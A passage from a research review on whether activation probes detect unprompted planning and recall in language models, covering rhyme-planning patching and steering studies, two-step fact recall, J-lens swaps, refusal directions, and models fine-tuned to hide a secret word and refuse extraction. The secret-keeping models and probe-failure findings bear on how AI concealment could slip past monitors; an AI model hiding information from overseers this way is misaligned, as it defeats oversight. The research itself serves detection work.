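To test whether models use what the newline probe detects, Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding one from another. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fear", saved an activation, and inserted it while the model processed the same line ending in "fright". If the patch succeeds, the model writes a second line that rhymes with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

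| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the newline to any clear extent. In this model, patching the last word of the first line worked in early layers but stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. Five attention heads (parallel units that copy information between tokens) in layers 28 and 30 moved most of the information from that word to the newline. The largest effect from a single layer was 63 per cent, but the test used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

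The high figures for the last word are weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because replacing the activation for "fright" with the one for "fear" is close to editing the prompt. A model that used the rhyme word only when it reached the end of its own line would respond in the same way. The newline has no sound, so an effect there shows that the model has moved information about the rhyme to that position before it starts to write.

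Maar and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion by steering. They took 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, computed the difference between the mean activations for two sounds, and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token. Across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering at the last word changed the rhyme. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and to the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not to the newline after the second, where no rhyme is due. The equivalent feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond specifically to the newline.

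A probe on Llama-3.1-70B's newline activations can therefore predict the rhyme from information that the model does not use at that position. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the output, but if a monitor reported "the model is planning" on this basis, the causal test would contradict it.

### Whether the earlier words fit the rhyme

Backward planning is harder to measure, because a line can change without becoming a better lead-up to its rhyme. Maar and colleagues measured it by giving the model only the second line, without its last word, and asking it to supply that word. With the first line removed, the model has no rhyme to match and can predict the word only from the rest of the second line. In one case, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden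 light". The words "bathed in a golden" suggest "light" even without the first line.

In all 23 models, the regenerated word had the right rhyme sound more often than chance, which Maar and colleagues estimated from how often the other rhyme sounds came up. Lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

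Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of couplets, compared with about 60 per cent for their normal rhyming, so they did some forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed. To test whether those words helped the model reach the new rhyme, they gave it the original and changed lines, each without its last word, and kept steering towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line.

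Differences between the two tests could explain much of this disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while they measured, which pushes the model towards the new rhyme whatever the preceding words are and could hide a small contribution from them. Maar and colleagues removed the steering and the first line, leaving only those preceding words. Their test is more sensitive, but it also counts very short plans, since a phrase like "in the" before "night" is enough to beat chance.

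The mechanism also suggests that much of the planning happens late. In the Qwen3 models, features that signal the approaching end of the line cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which usually matter only towards the end of the second line. In some of Hanna and Ameisen's couplets, the models did use features for a specific upcoming word, often where the rhyme needed a short set-up such as "in the night". When the researchers activated these features in ordinary stories, larger models adapted the phrase before the word more often than smaller ones did. So the smaller open models probably do prepare for a rhyme, but mostly a few words ahead rather than a whole line.

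### The smallest models

Two studies of models with 1 or 2 billion parameters seem to show no planning at the newline. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) classify a feature as planning only if it points to a word that comes later in the output, and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token after that, and removes the later word. If the feature affects the later word only just before the model writes it, they classify the model as improvising.

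Researchers gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Anthropic researchers had used the same line to show planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features passed the test at any point in the line. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select the word.

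But Gemma-2-2B does plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python requires a sorting rule containing the index 1. After the name of the list, the model could write either a comma or a closing bracket, and a feature for the "1" eight tokens later was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket and ended the function, which then failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising across tasks, and even from one token to the next. A probe trained on one kind of planning therefore may not find the same process, even within a single program.

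Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that six methods working on the residual stream all failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. The target word never became the model's top prediction, even after 2,520 attempts with difference-of-means directions. Only transcoder features succeeded. In the best-documented example, they raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 0.457.

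This result is weak evidence against linear probes, because all six methods try to change the rhyme and none measures whether a trained probe can predict it. Jacopin also points to how he scored the methods. He counted a method as failed unless it made the target the most likely word, but credited the transcoder with any rise in probability. The failed methods also added the new rhyme without first suppressing the old one, and in one test suppression made the intervention's effect on attention about 13 times stronger.

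The successful intervention is not clear evidence of planning either. It worked at the last token of the prompt, after "And found a hidden passage", where the next word is the rhyme itself. This is too late to count as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Jacopin added in a July 2026 revision that later experiments had found no causal effect of the newline in either of his models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Ma and Rui also found no newline effect in any small model.

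The table sets out the studies side by side.

| Study | Models | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, 0.6B to 70B | Patching the newline changes the rhyme | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line's own words lead to it | In all models, though usually not through the newline |
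| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | The changed words make the new rhyme easier to reach | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | An intervention changes the predicted rhyme word | Only at the last token before the rhyme |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing one group of features changes the next word, a later word and the ending | Improvises the couplet, plans some code |

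Planning becomes easier to find as models grow, but size is not the only factor. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma uses information about the rhyme at the newline, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama does not. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is architecture or training. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about what counts as planning. Information about the rhyme is widespread, but its use at the newline is rare, and long-range preparation of the whole line is rarer still in open models.

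### Choosing between words that rhyme

Most of these experiments change the sound of the rhyme, so they don't show whether the model has chosen a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme with each other. They used only first lines after which the model ended the next line with the intended word at least 80 per cent of the time, and only a handful met this threshold. They computed a steering direction from these lines and applied it at the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. These effects are smaller than those of steering between rhyme sounds, and Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

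The evidence from Claude fits this suggestion. In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline. It normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs in construction as well as ending. According to Jacopin's summary of that work, inserting a planned word succeeded in 70 per cent of 25 poems, but features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined.

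*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the same idea with the J-lens. The method measures how strongly an activation points along the directions for two words and exchanges the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" ends up with 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light", while everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. In the couplet about the soldier who marched into the night, swapping "fight" for "light" changed an earlier word in the line. Both words rhyme with "night", so the sound of the rhyme cannot explain the change. The swap shows that a particular word influences what comes before it, which the newline probes do not show.

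### Longer plans

A model might also plan the content of a whole response. Researchers usually look for this by training a probe on activations at the end of the prompt to predict an attribute of the response. Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* and treated successful prediction as evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments and added a causal test. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A small nonlinear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals the model would choose. On Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of correct predictions with the share of cases found, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer. Random guessing would score about 0.25 if the four animals were equally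 common.

They then replaced the last token's activations, at every layer, with those from a story that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the new animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model tested, and in most cases the animal did not change. The probe may instead have picked up features of the opening sentence that make some animals more likely. The model could still attend to that sentence after the intervention, so a plan stored at earlier tokens would also have survived. But there was little sign of such a plan in the stories. In a typical continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, and the words before "fox" would suit many other animals.

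The same doubt applies to methods that describe a plan in words. In *ParaScopes* (2025), Pochinkov and colleagues took activations from models about to begin a new paragraph and used another run of a language model to decode the paragraph's subject. Learned decoders like this can miss a plan that exists if they are weak, and fluent ones can make a faint hint of the topic look like a detailed plan. A decoded outline therefore needs the same causal check as a predicted animal.

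An experiment by Maar and colleagues shows how such a check can work beyond poetry. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left after four of seven were lost, and began its answer with "Now there". Steering at the question mark towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93 per cent of cases and answer "1" in 58 per cent. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never answered "1", so the steering had altered something about the answer itself and not just the verb, at least on this prompt. The effect on the number was much smaller across the whole test set.

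### The missing experiment

All the planning probes above were trained on text that models produced without being told to plan. No known study has trained a probe on instructed planning and tested it on these tasks, so the existing results give an upper limit for performance but don't show how close such a probe would come to it. The experiment would not be difficult to run, and most of its parts already exist.

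Gemma-3-27B is the best open model to start with, because it uses the newline and responds at least partly to steering between individual words. The test set would contain first lines ending in "night", half of which lead the model to end the second line with "fight" and half with "light". The investigator would keep only first lines that produce the same ending at least 80 per cent of the time, as Maar and colleagues did. Maar and colleagues started with 20 couplets per word and kept a handful, so 200 test lines per word might require about a thousand candidates.

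The prompted training data could take two forms. In the first, the model is told to copy an unrelated two-line text while thinking about either "fight" or "light", and the investigator records the activation at the line break. Every prompt names both words, so most traces of its wording are the same for both labels. In the second, the prompt asks for a couplet and tells the model to choose its rhyme word before it begins. The label is the last word of the couplet. This version is closer to the target task, and the prompt names no word that could leave a trace in the activations. But if the model plans the same way with or without the instruction, a probe that transfers well to unprompted couplets would show only that the instruction made no difference.

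Several other readouts, all tested on the same lines, are needed to interpret the result:

| Readout | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on ordinary couplets | Gives the ceiling |
| Probe trained to think of a word while copying | Tests the usual way of building a probe |
| Probe trained on couplets with an instruction to choose first | Tests prompted planning without a named word |
| Probe trained on prompts that merely mention one of the words | Shows how much a trace of the word contributes |
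| Probe for the rhyme sound | Should be at chance, since all the lines need the same sound |
| Classifier that sees only the words of the first line | Shows how much the text gives away |
| J-lens directions for the two words | Gives a comparison that needs no prompted examples |

The main score would be the AUROC for telling "fight" lines from "light" lines. Suppose the ceiling is 0.80 and the copying probe scores 0.65. The copying probe then achieves (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.80 − 0.5), or half, of the possible improvement over chance. If the text classifier also scores 0.65, the copying probe may have learned nothing about the plan beyond what the word "soldier" suggests. As with deception probes, the investigator would have to choose the layer in advance or report results for every layer.

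A causal test would then show whether the probes' directions affect how the line ends. The investigator would exchange "fight" and "light" along each probe's directions at the newline, let the model write the line, and count how often the ending changes. Deleting the last word and having the model regenerate it without the first line would show whether the earlier words in the line had changed to fit the new ending. The investigator should report this test separately from the AUROC, since steering and detection gave different results in Luikham's deception experiments.

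If the copying probe fails but the probe trained on instructed couplets succeeds, holding a word in mind is probably a poor substitute for choosing a rhyme. If both fail while the ceiling is high and swapping along the ceiling probe's directions changes the line, then the model represents an unprompted plan differently from a prompted one. A ceiling near 0.5 would not show whether the probes transfer, because Gemma-3-27B may not choose its word that early. The experiment would then need a larger model, such as one of the Claude models in which researchers have already found a specific planned word represented at the start of the line.

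A probe for the act of planning, rather than for the planned word, needs a different test set because every couplet would count as a positive example. Nainani and colleagues' coding results could provide one. Their method labels individual tokens as planned or improvised within similar programs, so an investigator could train a probe on instructions to plan or not to plan, then test whether it scores the planned tokens higher than the improvised ones. These labels come from causal tests on a 2-billion-parameter model and exclude ambiguous cases, but they don't depend on anything the model was told to do.

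## Testing a probe on unprompted recall

A two-step question can be labelled with its hidden content before the model reads it. For example, whoever writes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" knows that the animal is a spider. With a couplet, nobody knows which word the model has planned until it finishes the line.

To test a probe for "spider", the investigator uses it to score the activations on the tokens before the answer. The positive examples are questions whose unstated intermediate is a spider. The negatives have the same form but a different animal, such as "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is". The positives also have to vary in how they describe the spider and in which fact about it they call for. If they all contained the phrase "spins webs", a probe could score well by detecting the word "webs".

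### What the label assumes

The label records the intermediate step a person would take, such as "spider" in a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, but the model may skip that step if it has memorised a direct link between webs and eight legs. The wording of the question may also suggest the answer, as the University of Washington's name suggests that its country is the United States. Or the model may guess, since few numbers are plausible answers to a question about legs. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that genuine recall, shortcuts and guesswork activate different mechanisms.

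If the model skipped the intermediate on 30 per cent of the questions, even a perfect probe would have an AUROC of 0.85 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5). A probe trained on two-step questions would have the same limit unless it learned surface cues.

Researchers can remove many of these questions in advance. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) describes SOCRATES, a dataset that excludes a question if the entity it names and its answer appear in the same piece of training text. It also excludes questions whose intermediate entity is obvious from a name, and relations with several correct answers, such as a person's children. The first filter is approximate because the researchers did not have the models' exact training data, so they checked the filter with web searches.

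A second filter removes facts the model can't recall. *Silent Dissent* started with 45,595 two-step statements and kept a statement only if the model could complete the first step, the second step and the whole statement. This left between 3 and 9 per cent of the statements, depending on the model. Checking the two steps separately would not have been enough. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that three open models could recall 86 to 91 per cent of the second steps but could answer only 51 to 55 per cent of the combined questions without writing out their reasoning.

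The wording of the check also matters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 per cent of the facts when given the passage leading up to each one. Without extra reasoning, they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent of them, where recall required mostly correct answers to four differently worded questions. A model may therefore recall that spiders spin webs when asked in one wording but not in another. The investigator should check each step in wording close to that of the two-step question, and sample several answers.

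A model can pass all these checks and still use a shortcut, so the investigator also needs a causal test.

### Replacing the spider with an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this test on Claude models. When the researchers swapped the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every token, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the true intermediate with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

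If the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", the intermediate swap could have changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than the answer swap. If it had worked only through an overlap with the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

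An arithmetic problem with two hidden steps shows the same order. When Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the J-lens ranking about 71 per cent of the way through the layers. The second, 42, reached the top about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered causally.

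Failed swaps don't prove that the model took a shortcut. In a related experiment, the prompts named an entity such as France and asked for its capital, language or continent. Swapping France for China changed all three answers, but across 16 kinds of question the method succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap, particularly number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way or represent them along directions that the J-lens doesn't capture.

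The researchers also deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts was essentially unchanged, but on trivia questions without answer options, the modified Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5. So J-lens content seems to matter more when a model has to produce a fact than when it only has to recognise one, and a probe tested on multiple-choice questions may be measuring a different process from recall without answer options.

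### Which part of a probe matters

The researchers also built probes for unstated intermediates without using the J-lens. For each intermediate, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it through different cues and asked different questions about it, and subtracted the average over all intermediates. These probes are examples of probes trained on unprompted recall, because the model was recalling the intermediates without being told to.

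They split each probe into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer to the one that fitted the new intermediate, across 90 two-step questions.

| Part swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words, without a probe | 60% |
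| J-lens part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder holds most of the variance but has little effect of its own. The fall from 28 to 6 per cent suggests that swapping the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to rebuild the new concept along J-lens directions.

Suppose a probe has length 1 and its J-lens part accounts for 12 per cent of its squared length. An activation that contains the whole pattern scores 1. Without the J-lens part, the activation still scores 0.88, even though that part produces most of the pattern's effect. An activation with only the J-lens part scores 0.12, so the probe will probably miss it.

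A probe that fits the high-variance part may still detect recall well, since the two parts may usually occur together. But instructions can separate them. When the model was told to imagine that JavaScript code was Python, the J-lens readout changed but little else did. So a probe trained on unprompted recall could do badly on instructed thought, or vice versa. Scoring the two parts of a probe separately can reveal this. A failure in the remainder alone would matter less for predicting the answer than a failure in the J-lens part.

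### Which token to read

The swaps in Claude changed every token at once, so they don't show where in the prompt the model uses the intermediate. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested individual tokens on Gemma-3-4B-it. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The J-lens ranked "Texas" highly on the "Dallas" token from layer 6, and ranked it first on the prompt's last token at layer 25, just before "Austin" replaced it.

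The model used the information in only one of these two readings. Swapping "Texas" for "California" on the "Dallas" token at layer 21 changed the answer to "Sacramento". Across similar questions, a swap on the city's name could redirect the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time, but the model did not use the state or country at the position where it gave the answer. Researchers often place probes on the last token of the prompt. Here, a probe on that token could correctly detect "Texas" but would be reading a copy that has no effect on the answer.

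The same study shows that a lens can also miss information that affects the answer. In tasks that asked for antonyms or French translations, Zahedi and colleagues could change the answer 80 to 88 per cent of the time by copying the whole activation for a different word, but at most 7 per cent of the time by swapping along J-lens directions. The lens was worse at reading words with many dictionary senses, perhaps because it averages over contexts in which such words are used differently. A supervised probe may therefore be better than the J-lens for an intermediate such as "flat" or "spring".

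*Silent Dissent* provides evidence from four other open models. Each model completed two-step statements while acting as one agent in a group discussion. The experimenters applied the J-lens to the last token before the answer and counted how often the unstated intermediate was among its top 100 words. They then subtracted the rate for a control entity from another fact of the same kind. In a separate condition, a coordinator ordered every agent to give a particular wrong answer, whatever it believed.

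| Model | Answering alone | Ordered to give a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.00 |

A model whose prompt supplies the answer doesn't need to work it out, so it may never recall the intermediate fact. The fact is still stored in the model, and a lens reading near zero shows at most that it was not active in a form the lens could detect. If the prompts in a probe's training set supply the answer, they may therefore remove the process the probe is supposed to learn.

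Even when the J-lens could read an intermediate, adding its direction did not always change the model's answer. Some agents gave in when the others unanimously asserted a wrong answer, and the experimenters tried to restore the original answer by adding the J-lens direction for its intermediate. This raised the share of original answers to 41 per cent in the smaller Qwen model, compared with 8 per cent when they added the direction for a control entity. In the larger Qwen model, the share reached 19 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the control. Adding the direction had no effect in Gemma, although the intermediate was about as readable there as in the larger Qwen model. However, they added only one direction at one token, and Gemma may use the intermediate elsewhere.

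### Information the model uses without naming it

Two experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* bear directly on whether a probe trained on requested information also works on information the model uses automatically. One experiment used the language of a passage, and the other used the number of characters in each line. In both, the researchers kept the passage the same and changed only the task. They then swapped J-lens directions, replacing those for the passage's language with those for another language, or those for line lengths in the forties with those for lengths in the sixties.

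| Information | Task | Is it in the J-lens? | Does the answer follow the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Name an author, a greeting or a currency from it | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Continue the passage | Yes | Almost never |
| Language | Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Almost never |
| Line length | Continue the passage with lines of the same width | Almost never | No |
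| Line length | Give the length | Yes | Yes |
| Line length | Give the first letter of the length | Yes, most often | Yes |

The language results come from eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks, so a probe trained to detect the language when the model has to name it would probably transfer to the other tasks. But after the swap replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens, the model still wrote Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage. It must have used some other representation of the language for these two tasks. A probe could therefore score perfectly in all four tasks and still be misleading about how the model writes Spanish and detects the French sentence.

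The line-length results, from 11 passages, are less favourable to transfer. In one passage, the model gave the length as 46 before the swap and 65 after it. When asked for the first letter of the length, it answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it. Number words appeared in the lens at 20 tokens when the model had to give the length, and at more when it had to find the first letter. When it only had to continue the passage, they did not appear at any token, and the swap did not change where it broke its lines.

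A probe trained on lengths the model was asked for may therefore miss the lengths it tracks automatically. This is an inference, because the researchers did not train a probe on one task and test it on the other. How badly the probe would do depends on its negative examples. Suppose the automatic count leaves a trace a in the activation, and asking for the count adds a second trace q at right angles to it. Suppose also that the squared length of a is 1 and that of q is 3. A probe for lines of 46 characters might then come out in either of these ways:

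| Negative examples | Direction learned | Score when asked | Score when continuing the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of other lengths, also with a question about length | a + q | 4 | 1 |
| The same lines without the question | q | 3 | 0 |

The first probe, with a threshold halfway between 0 and 4, would miss every automatic count. It might still rank lines of 46 characters above others, so a new threshold could make it work. The second probe would perform at chance, because its negatives also contain the automatic trace and the subtraction removes that trace. An investigator who wants to isolate the act of recall might well choose the second contrast, since it holds the text fixed.

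Two-step questions look more like the tasks in which the model had to name an author or find a first letter. The intermediate answer, such as "spider", appears in the lens, and changing it changes the final answer. A probe is therefore more likely to transfer to "spider" than to line length. Transfer is less likely for facts that the model uses in passing, such as the tense of a story or the gender of a character.

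### The closest evidence on transfer

No known study trains a probe on instructed recall and tests it on unprompted recall. The nearest evidence comes from Shi, who studied why models can repeat a newly learned fact but not reason with it. He fine-tuned three open models on altered facts, such as that a particular person is a citizen of Japan. The models were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time when asked directly about an altered fact, but only about 30 per cent of the time when asked who leads the person's country. Some wrong answers named the leader of the person's original country, and others were just "Japan".

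So a model can recall a fact when someone asks for it but fail to recall it as a step towards something else. The activations differed too. Shi took the activation at the end of the phrase that describes the intermediate, such as "the country she is a citizen of", and compared it with the unaltered model's activations for "This is about Japan" and for the same sentence with the old country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activation after fine-tuning was closer to the one for the old entity in most questions. A probe for "Japan" trained on direct questions would have been fitted to activations from when the model was about to say "Japan", then applied to activations that mostly still resembled the old country's.

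This gap might be specific to facts learned by fine-tuning. Shi's measurements provide a crude transfer test for facts the model already knew. Before any fine-tuning, the activation was closer to the reference point for the correct entity than to the one for the alternative in 77 per cent of 154 questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Choosing the nearer point is nearly the same as using a difference-of-means probe with one example on each side. A probe built from a bare mention therefore worked to some extent on unprompted recall.

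The figure is an imperfect measure of transfer. The reference sentences mention the entity but don't instruct the model to recall it. A person's name can hint at their country, so some of the agreement may come from the question's wording. But the model could answer only about half of the original questions, and in some of the others it may not have represented the right entity, which would lower the score.

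Shi also showed that the second step can use a representation taken from a mention. He replaced the activation at the end of the phrase with the one from "This is about Japan" and changed nothing else. In the Qwen2.5-7B models he had fine-tuned in the standard ways, this raised accuracy from between 0.21 and 0.28 to about 0.55. Using an activation for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20. The replacement worked only if he made it before later tokens had finished drawing information from the phrase.

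A direct test could combine Shi's materials with the probes from the Claude study. The investigator would train three probes for each intermediate, all on prompted text:

| Training prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Copy a sentence while thinking about spiders | A word held in mind on instruction |
| Name the animal in *Charlotte's Web* | A fact recalled because the prompt asks for it |
| "This is about spiders" | A mention without an instruction |

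The investigator would then test all three probes on the same two-step questions, none of which contains "spider" or the cues from the training prompts. The score of a probe trained on other two-step questions would serve as the ceiling. Gemma-3-4B-it represents the intermediate answer at both the descriptive phrase and the last token but uses it at only one of them, so the investigator should report scores for the two positions separately. If the probe for requested facts transferred but the copying probe failed, that would suggest the problem lies with holding a word in mind rather than with prompting in general.

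### Detecting whether the model knows a fact

Someone monitoring a model may care less about what it recalls than about whether it has learned the relevant fact. A model that lacks the fact should decline to answer, so researchers can check whether the activations that indicate a missing fact also control refusal.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented entities. The direction that detects invented entities had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with one that produces refusals. This similarity was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters.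 Unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.02.

The detection direction's low similarity to the refusal direction is weak evidence about what the model uses, because many different directions can detect the same thing. Galeone and colleagues built a second detection direction that also separated the groups almost perfectly, yet its similarity to the first was only 0.11. Steering gave mixed results. Adding the first detection direction cut made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent, whereas adding the second made refusals rarer. The samples were small, and invented names may be easy to spot from their spelling, although a readout from a single attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones.

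Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, ran a stricter test. Steering can push an activation far beyond any value it normally takes, so they used only values the model produces on ordinary questions. They paired a question about an entity the model knew with one about an entity it didn't. They then exchanged the two activations' values along one direction and measured how often the model declined to answer:

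installation = (rise in declining when the known entity gets the unknown entity's value) / (natural difference)

removal = (fall in declining when the unknown entity gets the known entity's value) / (natural difference)

A score of 1 means that the direction accounts for the whole difference between known and unknown entities.

| Direction | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Published feature for unknown entities, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
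| Published feature for known entities, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference of means, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference of means, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Strong steering with the published feature for unknown entities raised the rate of declining from 33 to 79 per cent, which made the feature look like a control for refusal, but at natural values it had almost no effect. Llama declined 44.75 percentage points more often for unknown entities than for known ones. Giving known entities the unknown value raised their rate of declining by about 40 points, but giving unknown entities the known value lowered theirs by only about 3. The direction is therefore almost enough to make Llama decline but hardly necessary at that token, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

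Some detection directions are more effective. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for familiar entities could increase or decrease refusals. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports directions that control refusal for several reasons, including gaps in the model's knowledge. These directions came from pairs of prompts that differed only in the reason for refusing. But both results rely on steering, and Che and Li show that steering along a direction can succeed even when the direction has almost no effect at its natural values.

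In one of their experiments, models answered questions about an entity more accurately when the question used its common name than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. The difference was 11.2 percentage points over 500 pairs of questions. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of the feature that detects known entities changed accuracy by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The activation at that token and layer therefore contained the information needed for recall, but the known-entity feature did not.

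## Training a known hidden state into a model

When a model writes a couplet or answers a two-step question, researchers can only infer what it represents while doing so. They can instead create a known hidden state and test whether a probe finds it. They can fine-tune a model to keep a secret word, train it to print a symbol when it holds a certain belief, or add a concept's direction to its activations.

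### A secret word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* uses a version of the Taboo task with five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. The researchers made the models in four steps:

1. They collected conversations in which an assistant gives clues to the word, and filtered out the word itself and variants such as its plural.
2. For half of the models, they added refusals to direct requests for the word. They called these models strict and the others cooperative.
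3. For half of each group, they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction-following data.
4. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each dataset, training it to predict only the assistant's side of the conversation.

This produced 20 models, four for each word. The cooperative models' hints contained the word in at most 6.3 per cent of cases, and the strict models refused at least 90 per cent of attempts to extract it.

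The researchers recorded activations while the models gave hints, responded to extraction attempts, produced a fixed reply, thought about the word on instruction, or answered unrelated questions. The instructed-thought and hint conditions match the distinction between prompted and unprompted processes. "Picture the word in your head" is an instruction to think about the word, whereas "Hint me" is a request only for a clue that depends on that thought. Neither prompt names the word, so the activations contain no trace of a mention. Training a probe on instructed thought and testing it on hints therefore comes close to the missing experiment on recall.

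The researchers ran this test as part of a larger transfer matrix, in which they trained each probe to identify the hidden word from one combination of model type, data mixture and condition, then tested it on all the others. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They describe accuracy on these other combinations as high, and conclude that the word leaves a trace that is not specific to one prompt or training method.

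But some of these probes may have detected the model instead of the word, because fine-tuning can give each model peculiarities that persist whatever the prompt. The matrix has 16 combinations and so 240 mismatched pairs, and in 48 of them the training and test activations come from the same five models. The other 192 are better evidence because they test a probe on different models, although models with the same secret still share some training conversations.

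The next table shows how serious this problem is. The researchers trained a separate probe in each condition and tested it on other responses from the same models. They also tried an activation oracle, which could not have learned the fine-tuned models' peculiarities because it was trained only on the original Qwen3-8B. The oracle's scores are for models trained without ordinary data and are averaged over the five words.

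| Condition | Probe | Oracle on cooperative models | Oracle on strict models |
|---|---|---|---|
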